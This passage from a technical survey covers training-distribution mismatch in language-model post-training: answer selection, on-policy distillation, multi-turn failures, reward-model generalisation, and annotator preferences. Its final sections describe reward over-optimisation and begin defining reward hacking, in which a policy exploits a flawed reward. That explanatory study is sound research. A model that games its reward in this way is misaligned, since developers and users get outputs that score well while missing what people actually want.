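Their first experiment used about 80,800 coding, mathematics and logic prompts, with answers that came from six other models and were filtered for correctness. The table shows average benchmark scores after training on answers chosen in different ways.

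| Base model | Original dataset | Answers from the strongest model | Three times as many answers | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

The strongest model, Llama 3.1 405B, was usually no better a source than the original dataset. GRAPE did best every time, but its largest gain may be inaccurate because two of the nine scores behind Qwen's 45.1 are identical to Llama 3.2 3B's scores on the same tests, which looks like a copying error.

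GRAPE also worked on ordinary instruction data. From the public data for two open models, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2, Zhang and colleagues took 350,400 prompts that had at least two answers. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.9 after training on answers selected with GRAPE, 32.8 after training on randomly selected answers, and 33.2 after training on all 1.58 million available examples.

GRAPE reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it, because the model still trains on text written by others. GRAPE also favors good answers, so the training data may contain few examples of recovering from a mistake.

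#### When the answers are too familiar

A model's own answers can be worse training data than the original dataset, even though the model finds them likely. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, had it generate new answers, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.4, compared with 36.8 when trained on the original dataset, and two other models also did worse. Zhang and colleagues blame a loss of variety in the answers.

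In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that a rule much like GRAPE's can also choose answers that are too familiar. For each of 5,000 mathematics problems, they collected 33 worked solutions from 11 teacher models, then trained five student models on one solution per problem. Compared with random choice, choosing the solution to which the student assigned the highest probability raised the average score by only 0.7 points for Qwen2.5 7B and lowered it by 0.6 for Qwen3 4B, but raised it by 3.2 for Qwen3 14B.

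Their own rule divides the sum of the ranks of a solution's tokens by the sum of their surprisals. A token's rank is its place in the student's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least likely, and its surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. The ratio is low when the student gives the tokens low probabilities but ranks them near the top, so the text is new to the student but close to what it would write. Choosing the solutions with the lowest ratio beat random choice by 6 to 9 points for all five students.

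These results don't directly contradict GRAPE's, since Yang and colleagues used only mathematics problems with long worked solutions, and their candidate answers came from a different set of teachers. But the results make it hard to recommend always choosing the most likely answer.

### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a smaller or weaker model, the student, to imitate a teacher model. In the usual version the teacher writes the answers. In on-policy distillation the student writes them and the teacher grades every token. This is close to DAgger, with a model in place of the human expert:

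1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads that answer and calculates the probability it would have given to each token, given the same preceding text.
3. Each token receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. The training algorithm makes tokens with higher rewards more likely, and the student writes new answers.

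If the student gave a word a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 1%, the reward is ln(0.01/0.5), or about −3.9. The average penalty over the student's own writing is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. Reinforcement learning also trains on the student's answers, but it often gives only one score for a whole answer, which doesn't show where the answer went wrong.

In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) developed a general version that can mix the student's answers with fixed ones and use other measures of divergence. Their students were small T5 models with 77 million to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. On average, training the students on their own answers improved them 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on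 arithmetic. The measure of divergence used in the steps above often gives better but less varied answers.

On-policy distillation has since become common. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* described training Qwen3 8B to solve problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The model scored 60% after SFT on 400,000 prompts, and on-policy distillation raised this to 70% with about 77,000 more. The company estimated that SFT would need about 2 million prompts in total to reach the same score, and 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether generating the SFT answers is counted. The 2 million figure is an extrapolation, but Qwen's developers had reported a similar advantage over reinforcement learning, with on-policy distillation scoring 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours and reinforcement learning scoring 67.6% after 17,920.

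The same post reports that Qwen3 32B became worse at following instructions even when ordinary SFT used text the model had written itself. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so training moves the model away from its starting point and the stored answers gradually become off-policy. In on-policy distillation, the student keeps writing new answers, and the fixed teacher pulls it back.

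#### What the teacher has to provide

Fu, Huang and colleagues point out that a teacher can only help if its judgements are useful on text that the student wrote. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher, which could solve the problem, penalised the phrases that led the student to the wrong answer. It did not penalise the answer itself, because that was predictable from the reasoning before it.

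This probably limits how much the student learns about recovering from mistakes. It learns to avoid the first mistake, but after making one, it learns to do what the teacher would do, even if the teacher would continue the mistake. In terms of the imitation-learning bound, the training covers the learner's own states, but u is small only if the expert can recover from them.

The student must also be good enough to begin with. Agarwal and colleagues started from models that had already been through SFT, because a teacher can give little useful feedback on nonsense. The method also can't readily teach something the student would never write, since the teacher grades only what the student produces. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that the two models need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must have abilities that are new to the student, which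 a higher benchmark score alone doesn't guarantee.

*On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of later research, reports that token-by-token grading is surprisingly brittle on long tasks, where compounding errors matter most.

### Requests revealed over several turns

Conversations provide a natural test of all this, because each reply becomes part of the context for the next. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete requests from six kinds of task and split each into small pieces. They then tested 15 models in three main ways:

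- The model received the original request in one message.
- It received all the pieces in one message, as a list.
- A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, and the model could reply after each.

When the models received all the pieces at once in a list, they kept 95.1% of their performance on the original requests, so the rewording did little harm. When the pieces arrived over several turns, performance fell by an average of 39%. In a smaller experiment with two models, performance also fell when a request was split across just two turns.

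Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. Models' scores in their best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. This is what one would expect if some conversations go wrong early and never recover. The models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too soon, and then kept relying on that answer after the user supplied new information.

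Another of their tests nearly isolates the effect of the model's own words. At the end of the conversation, the simulated user repeated every piece of the request in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, up from 59.1 without the reminder. It scored 90.9 when given the same pieces at the start of a new conversation. The final message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so the earlier conversation probably accounts for most of the 14-point difference.

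In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify the causes of wrong final answers. GPT-4o attributed 70–90% of them to wrong or misleading earlier replies by the tested model. The researchers included only problems that the model usually solved when it had all the information at once. This makes sense for studying conversations, but it also excludes many cases where the last step was too hard, so the share of all errors caused by earlier replies is probably lower.

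#### How much of the drop comes from training

The best evidence comes from *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026), which retrained the models on school mathematics problems split into pieces. It first used SFT to teach each model to wait or ask for missing details. The model then wrote its own replies throughout a conversation, while a frozen copy of the original model received the whole problem in one message. The training brought the model's token probabilities for the final answer closer to the frozen copy's. Because the teacher was a copy of the original model, its only advantage was having the whole problem at once.

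For Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 71.5% when it received all the pieces in one message, the results over several turns were:

| Training | Accuracy over several turns | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 0% |
| SFT on example conversations | 55.6% | 41% |
| SFT, then distillation with prewritten earlier replies | 60.0% | 57% |
| SFT, then distillation with the model's own earlier replies | 71.7% | all of it |

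The last two rows differ mainly in who wrote the earlier replies, and that difference accounts for 11.7 points, or 44% of the original gap. This is unusually direct evidence that training should include contexts the model itself generates. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the full method closed 75–100% of the gap.

The results show that, for small models on this kind of task, most of the drop is avoidable. They don't show that the original training data caused 75–100% of it, because new training can fix a problem that the original data did not cause. The new training also taught the models to wait until the user has supplied everything, a habit that suits this test very well. The simulated users always cooperated, and the test set had only about 100 problems. To measure the cause, researchers would have to train two assistants identically except for the conversations in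 their data, and none of these studies did that.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that users leave out information and express themselves in individual ways, so a model has to guess what an average user would mean, and better training or a larger model cannot supply what is missing. As evidence, they point out that the proportional drop in Laban and colleagues' experiment was similar for models of very different sizes. They also consider an early guess reasonable, because developers train models to be helpful and often penalise evasive replies.

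Their argument is convincing for requests that remain ambiguous to the end. It explains this experiment less well, because the user eventually supplied every detail and retraining recovered most of the loss. The similar drops across model sizes could also mean that developers trained all these models in similar ways.

All 15 models that Laban and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the 39% figure may not apply to current assistants. It also doesn't measure how often real conversations fail, because the researchers designed every conversation to withhold information. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) bases its test on six ways that models lost track of real production conversations. Its developers also audited further conversations that a filter had flagged as likely failures, and found genuine model errors that had little to do with keeping track of earlier turns. Better multi-turn training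 would probably leave many of those errors unfixed.

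## How reward models fail on prompts and answers they were not trained on

A reward model, like the teacher in on-policy distillation, is useful only if it accurately scores the text the policy writes. Developers train the reward model on comparisons between older answers, then use it to score new answers, often to new prompts. The people who judged the older answers may also have different preferences than the finished model's users.

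### The preference model and its loss

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Adding the same number to every answer's score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

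To fit the scores, the developer minimises the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

A pair adds 0.69 to the total if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower.

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) define this average over prompts from the prompt pool, pairs of answers from the policy that supplied them, and people from the annotator pool. The developer chooses all three, and changing any of them can change the fitted scores. New prompts cause prompt shift, and new answers cause response shift. Changing the annotators can alter which answer counts as better, so it is closer to concept shift than to covariate shift.

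### Changing the prompts and the answers separately

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested an English reward model that scores summaries of posts. To change the prompts and answers separately, they translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They then measured how often the model still ranked the better summary first.

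| Posts (prompts) | Summaries (answers) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Guessing would score 50%, so translating the summaries removed about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing, and translating the posts removed about 9%. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. It rose when the answers changed, which means the model's accuracy fell more than its confidence did.

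The small effect of changing the prompts may be a sign that the reward model partly ignores them. LeVine and colleagues also replaced words in the prompts at random, and found that even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than they expected. A reward model that can often pick the better summary without a readable post is probably relying on features of the summary itself, such as fluency. It might then give a high score to a fluent summary that misrepresents the post.

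When answers were randomly altered in mild ways, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. With severe changes, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on ordinary answers. Slightly unfamiliar answers may therefore be riskier than very strange ones, because the scores are less likely to show that something is wrong.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) used more natural changes. For prompt shift, they trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, with the same labelers judging both. For response shift, they trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 judged answers from several models. For the test, two newer models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and a version of it with further preference training, answered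 UltraFeedback's prompts, and GPT-4 judged the new answers in the same way.

The prompt-shift test doesn't isolate one kind of shift as well as the translation experiment does, because summaries of news articles also read differently from summaries of Reddit posts. In practice, a developer can rarely change the prompts without changing the answers. The two tests also used different datasets, so they can't show which kind of shift does more harm. Lin and colleagues designed them to compare two kinds of reward model, and one kind did consistently worse on both.

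### Explicit and implicit reward models

An explicit reward model is a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and answer into a score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't train a separate reward model, but the policy it produces can serve as one. Its implicit reward for an answer is:

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the trained policy, π_ref is the model before DPO, and β is a constant. An answer's reward is positive if training has made it more likely and negative if less likely. Both kinds of reward model can use the same comparisons and the same loss.

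Besides the controlled tests, Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on each of three preference datasets, using three base models, and tested each reward model on its own dataset and five others. Both kinds averaged about 77% accuracy on their own datasets. On the other datasets, the explicit models averaged 66% and the implicit ones 63%. The explicit model did better in over 90% of these comparisons, but changing the dataset lowered accuracy by at least 10 points for both kinds, far more than the difference between them.

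Some of that drop could arise because the other datasets are harder. Comparing models on the same test set avoids this problem. These are the accuracies of explicit reward models built on Gemma 2B:

| Training data | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on Chatbot Arena | Tested on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 74.4% | 58.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 66.2% | 74.1% | 54.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 67.4% | 70.4% |

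Chatbot Arena contains the judgements of visitors to a model-comparison site, and HH-RLHF contains people's judgements of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The reward model trained on UltraFeedback did as well on Arena as the one trained on Arena, perhaps because UltraFeedback is much larger and draws on many sources. But its accuracy on HH-RLHF was only 58%, 12 points below that of the model trained on HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF includes comparisons about harmlessness, so its annotators may have been applying a different standard, and a larger UltraFeedback wouldn't necessarily help.

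The choice between explicit and implicit reward models also affected the policy. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with DPO, then trained it for two more rounds in which it answered new prompts and a reward model picked its best and worst answers. Gemma's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

#### Why the two generalise differently

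One possible explanation was that the implicit model has a harder task, because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. The implicit reward model learned to distinguish correct from incorrect routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, even though it couldn't generate a single correct route.

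Razin and colleagues instead traced the difference to wording. An explicit reward model scores an answer from its internal representation, so raising the score of one answer tends to raise the scores of others with similar representations. The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. If training makes "The shop is shut" more likely, "The store is closed" may stay as likely as before or even become less likely, although it means the same thing.

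Researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, using six base models. The explicit models usually did better on ordinary test answers and on answers they had paraphrased or translated. The implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code.

This complicates the 2024 conclusion that implicit rewards generalise worse. Lin and colleagues had already found some exceptions. On a set of reasoning comparisons, for example, the implicit model scored 73.6% and the explicit model 62.0% after training on Arena, although the explicit model scored higher after training on either of the other two datasets. The evidence favours explicit reward models when new answers express familiar content in new words, which is common when a newer model answers the same prompts. It doesn't clearly favour either kind when the subject changes.

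### Why unlimited data may not be enough

During reinforcement learning, the policy's answers gradually become less like the ones in the preference data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the reward model's scores then become biased, even if the original data contained unlimited comparisons.

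The argument assumes that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces human judgement exactly. The fitted model then has its smallest errors where most of the data lie. Suppose that people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, but that the reward model can only fit a straight line. If the answers in the data have 50 to 150 words, the best line slopes upwards. If the policy later writes answers of 150 to 250 words, the reward model still rewards extra length, although the best line for those answers is flat. A million more comparisons between short answers would only make the estimate of the upward slope more precise.

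Let π₁ be the supervised model that wrote the original answers and πᵢ the policy later in training. With unlimited data, the reward model's fitted parameters minimise the expected loss on answers from π₁. Once the two policies differ, a different set of parameters generally minimises the loss on answers from πᵢ, so the developer is training the policy with a reward model that fits its current answers less well than it could.

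Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, but even large ones can have this problem because, as Munos and colleagues point out, scores can't represent some patterns of preference. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can put each winner above its loser. The best-fitting scores then depend on how often each pair appears in the data, which depends on the policy that wrote the answers. Munos and colleagues propose a model that reads both answers and predicts which one people would choose. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, its predictions wouldn't depend on the policy that supplied the answers, though they would still depend on the annotators.

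Neither argument shows how large the bias is in practice. A good reward model might match human judgement closely enough to make the bias negligible, and the lack of data on the new kinds of answer might matter more than the bias.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues' correction gives each stored comparison an importance weight, the factor by which the policy's training has changed the chance of generating that pair:

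weight = [πᵢ(preferred | x) · πᵢ(rejected | x)] / [π₁(preferred | x) · π₁(rejected | x)]

If the policy has become three times as likely to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The prompt's frequency and the annotators' preference cancel out of the formula because the method assumes that neither changes. The method therefore corrects for response shift but not for new prompts or different annotators.

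The full method works as follows:

1. Train the policy against the original reward model on 100,000 sampled answers.
2. Calculate the weight of every stored comparison under the new policy.
3. Retrain the reward model on the same comparisons with these weights.
4. Continue training the policy against the new reward model. Penalise it for drifting from its latest version instead of from the original supervised model.

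Steps 2 to 4 can be repeated. In most of the experiments, a larger reward model replaced people in both labelling the training comparisons and judging the results. The table shows how often each model beat a reference answer. "Two rounds" means the researchers corrected the reward model once, and "three rounds" means they corrected it twice.

| Model and task | Supervised model | DPO | Standard reinforcement learning | Two rounds | Three rounds |
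|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

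The gains over standard reinforcement learning are large for summaries and smaller for chat. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judged the summaries instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4% after three rounds. The method added about 19% to the training time.

It is much less clear that the importance weights produced these gains. The probability of an answer is a product over all its tokens, so the weights can become enormous. If the new policy makes each token just 10% more likely, a pair of 50-token answers gets a weight of nearly 14,000. To keep a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues capped the ratio at 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. By their formula, no pair can get a weight above about 1.002, and a pair that has become a million times less likely still gets about 0.99. The reward model therefore trains on almost the same data as before.

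A separate experiment suggests that most of the benefit came from step 4. With Pythia 1B on summaries, standard reinforcement learning won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing only the reference model for the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method with two rounds reached 68.6%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 1.1-point difference between the last two could easily be chance. Making the weights stronger didn't consistently help or hurt. A useful further test would retrain the reward model with every weight set to exactly 1.

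Gaps in the data also limit this method. A language model gives every possible answer a probability above zero, but a dataset contains only a finite number of answers. If the data in the word-count example had no answers longer than 200 words, no set of weights could show that people dislike them.

### Using unlabelled answers or collecting new judgements

A developer often has plenty of new prompts and answers but no judgements of them. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, developed a method for this situation called DIAL. It uses labelled comparisons from a source domain and unlabelled text from a target domain, and trains one language model with two added parts:

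- A critic learns to distinguish source text from target text using the language model's internal representations. The language model in turn learns representations that make the two harder to distinguish.
- A reward head learns to score answers from the labelled source comparisons.

If good answers from the source and target domains have similar representations, the reward head can score target answers without target labels. Wu and Choudhury prove that the target error is at most the source error plus a term proportional to the distance between the two domains. Their analysis assumes that the same standard for judging answers applies in both.

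The table compares DIAL with training on source labels alone and with training on target-domain labels. The first three rows give average accuracy, and the last gives the correlation with human scores.

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Formal writing to ordinary internet posts | 67% | 70% | 73% |
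| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| Short passages to full student essays | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

DIAL performed as well as training on target labels when transferring across languages, but it closed less than a fifth of the gap when transferring from short passages to essays. Judging a whole essay requires skills, such as assessing its structure, that a model doesn't learn from short passages, and making the representations similar doesn't add those skills.

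In the language experiment, the researchers translated Reddit answers from English and kept the original preferences, so their "target labels" still record what English-speaking Reddit users liked. The experiment shows that a reward model can apply those preferences to Korean text, but it doesn't test whether Korean speakers share them.

Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that DIAL can match the wrong things. If the source task is to pick the vegetable from a group of fruits, and the target task is to pick the fruit from a group of vegetables, the model could match fruit with fruit and learn to pick whatever is not a fruit. It would then be wrong on every target example. More varied target data would make this less likely.

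They also used DIAL during reinforcement learning, treating the policy's latest answers as the target domain. On a task where the model should answer some questions and refuse others, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out questions than it did with a fixed reward model.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, also used unlabelled answers from the latest policy. They had noticed that a reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt became more alike as the policy changed. Before each update on the old comparisons, their method adjusts the reward model to spread out its scores for the new answers. In human evaluations on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the policy beat the original supervised model 44% of the time after one round, 69% after three and 65% after four. Results on harmlessness and summaries also improved for three or four rounds before declining.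 Spreading out the scores provides no new evidence about which answers people prefer.

New judgements do provide that evidence. The developers of Llama 2 repeatedly collected comparisons and retrained their reward model on them to keep up with the changing policy. Dou and colleagues describe this approach as expensive and slow, but it is the only one of these methods that can detect a change in what people want. The essay results suggest that developers should spend their labelling budget first on tasks that require new kinds of judgement, and rely on transfer for changes of language or style.

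### Whose preferences the scores represent

New labels help only if the right people provide them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes a pool in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced ones with caveats. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the loss is lowest when direct answers score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than nuanced ones. That difference accurately reflects the pool, but optimisation turns a modest majority into a nearly universal style. If the two styles start out equally likely and the penalty for drifting from the original model has a weight of 0.1, the policy that best balances reward and penalty gives direct answers about 58 times as often as nuanced ones.

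If a reward model favours direct answers but only 45% of users prefer them, it rewards the wrong style for most users. A developer who knew each annotator's preference could correct this by giving less weight to annotators who prefer direct answers. The policy would then mostly write nuanced answers, which would suit the majority but not the 45% who prefer direct ones.

Small changes in the annotator pool can also have large effects. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three groups of nearly equal size judge three possible answers, and their combined preferences form a cycle. A policy that maximises a single reward always gives the first answer if one group makes up slightly less than a third of the pool, and always gives the second if that group makes up slightly more. Munos and colleagues instead propose finding a policy that no other policy would beat on average, which in this example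 gives each answer about a third of the time. This keeps some variety, but it doesn't give each user the answer they want.

Real annotator pools differ from the public, as InstructGPT's did. Gârbacea cites findings by Santurkar and colleagues that language models' opinions correlated more closely with those of liberal, educated and Western groups than with those of other groups, with differences in correlation of up to 0.3. These findings don't show how much the annotators contributed, because models also learn opinions from their pretraining text. Gârbacea also cites more direct evidence from Fleisig and colleagues that models can predict the majority's judgements well while systematically mispredicting those of minority annotators.

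One remedy is to include information about the user in the reward model's input. The model can then score the same answer differently for someone who likes short answers and someone who likes detail, instead of averaging their preferences. The developer still needs comparisons from both kinds of user and has to learn enough about each user to apply the right preference. Collecting that information creates privacy risks and could make it easier to manipulate people.

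The main objection to this approach is that some standards should be the same for everyone. A model that behaves differently for each user is harder for outsiders to audit, and it shouldn't present a false claim as fact because the user likes it. Gârbacea accepts this and proposes that tone, length, format and technical level could vary by user, but factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of other people should not. Sensitive and value-laden topics would need safeguards such as transparency and user control.

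This is a sensible division, but the choice of annotators matters just as much. Developers still need people to decide what counts as dangerous advice or a fair summary of a dispute, and a narrow pool could apply its own assumptions to everyone. Developers therefore need annotators with relevant expertise and varied backgrounds, and a way to settle disagreements other than averaging.

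## How the mismatch grows or shrinks from one training stage to the next

Developers often use similar prompts for SFT, reward modelling and preference optimisation. If those prompts leave out a kind of request, the model is weak on it after SFT, the reward model scores answers to it less accurately, and preference optimisation includes few examples of it. These effects could compound, although a later stage can also correct problems from an earlier one.

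### The penalised objective

Most preference optimisation methods pursue the same goal, which Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, write in roughly this form:

maximise, averaged over prompts x from D: (average reward r(x, y) of the policy's answers) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the starting model π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Each part depends on an earlier choice of data:

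- D is the set of prompts the developer chose for this stage.
- The reward r comes from comparisons, so it depends on which prompts, answers and judges the developer used for them.
- The starting model usually comes from SFT, so it depends on the SFT prompts and answers.

The best possible policy has a simple formula, in which Z(x) just makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

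Training therefore multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. If β is 0.1 and a good answer scores 0.2 higher than every alternative, its odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A starting probability of 50% then becomes 88%, but one of 0.1% becomes only 0.7%.

The formula has no term for how common a prompt is. With unlimited training and a perfectly flexible model, the best policy for tool tasks would be the same whether they made up 2% or 20% of D. But real models share parameters among requests and train for a limited time, so the proportions matter.

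Gaps in SFT coverage also make it hard to choose how strong the penalty should be. The starting model does badly on requests that SFT covered poorly, which is a reason to let the policy move further from it. But if the preference data have the same gaps, the reward model is least reliable on those requests, which is a reason to keep the policy close.

### A two-round example

In a very simple form of preference optimisation, the model writes two answers to each prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the higher score and trains the model to match the quality of the answers kept. Let p be the chance that an answer is good, and a the chance that the reward model ranks a good answer above a bad one. Then:

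new p = p² + 2p(1 − p)a

Both answers are good with probability p², and the ranking matters only when exactly one is good. The gain from each round is p(1 − p)(2a − 1). The starting figures here are illustrative:

| | Covered requests | Uncovered requests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 80% | 60% | |
| Good answers at the start | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| After one round | 82.6% | 34.2% | 48 points |
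| After two rounds | 91.2% | 38.7% | 53 points |

If the reward model were 80% accurate on both kinds of request, the first round would leave the gap at 40 points and the second would narrow it to 34. The gap therefore widens because SFT and reward model training use the same unrepresentative prompts.

If the reward model's accuracy on uncovered requests is below 50%, optimisation makes the answers to them worse. At 40%, for example, the share of good answers would fall from 30% to 25.8% in one round. Accuracy could be this low if the reward model had learned to favour long answers and the uncovered requests needed short ones.

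The gap eventually stops widening. If the ranking accuracies stayed at 80% and 60%, it would still be about 53 points after a third round and would fall to 50 after a fourth, because the covered requests would have little room left to improve. In practice the accuracies would change, because a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from the ones it was trained on.

There is some evidence that preference optimisation gains less from prompts the model answers badly. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, had models answer each prompt ten times and used the average reward to measure difficulty. They then ran DPO on the hardest quarter of the prompts, or on equally large samples of the rest. The win rate of a lightly tuned Llama 3.1 8B model, adjusted for answer length, rose from 18.1% to 24.2% with the hard prompts and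 to 29.5% with the easier ones. For the stronger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the results were almost equal, at 34.3% and 34.8%.

Xiao and colleagues found that leaving out the hardest quarter of the prompts slightly improved the overall score of the two weaker models they tested. A developer who followed that score would remove the prompts on which the model did worst. The score came from a general set of 805 questions, so it doesn't show how the change affected the models' answers to requests like the ones removed.

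### Over-optimisation

Choosing the better of two answers is very mild optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied much stronger optimisation. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label comparisons, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels, and then optimised against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

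If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the results, the gold score followed these curves:

- choosing the best of n answers: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Training reward models on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

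Overoptimization also occurs in methods that skip the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing it in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data limits the possible improvement. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the limit on KL divergence and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then:

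improvement ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

This kind of curve explained 97–99% of the variation in results from tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Adding comparisons raises the data's limit slowly. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%.

Applying the bound separately to each kind of request, which Aouad and colleagues did not do, gives a rough idea of how much coverage matters. Suppose 80,000 comparisons are relevant to short questions and 2,000 to tool tasks. The limit on improvement is only about 17% lower for tool tasks. But the data run out at a KL divergence of about 8 nats for tool tasks and 12 for short questions, so a KL limit chosen for short questions would allow too much optimisation on tool tasks. With no relevant comparisons, the possible improvement is zero. This is too pessimistic for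 a real reward model, which can learn something about one kind of request from another, but it suggests that missing coverage is a much bigger problem than low coverage.

### Two kinds of reward hacking

Rare examples cause a further problem because their labels are noisy. Even a clearly worse answer sometimes wins. Over hundreds of comparisons this averages out, but a single comparison can easily go the wrong way. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, describe two ways this can harm the policy:

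- In Type I reward hacking, a bad answer that appears rarely in the data wins by luck, and training makes it much more likely.
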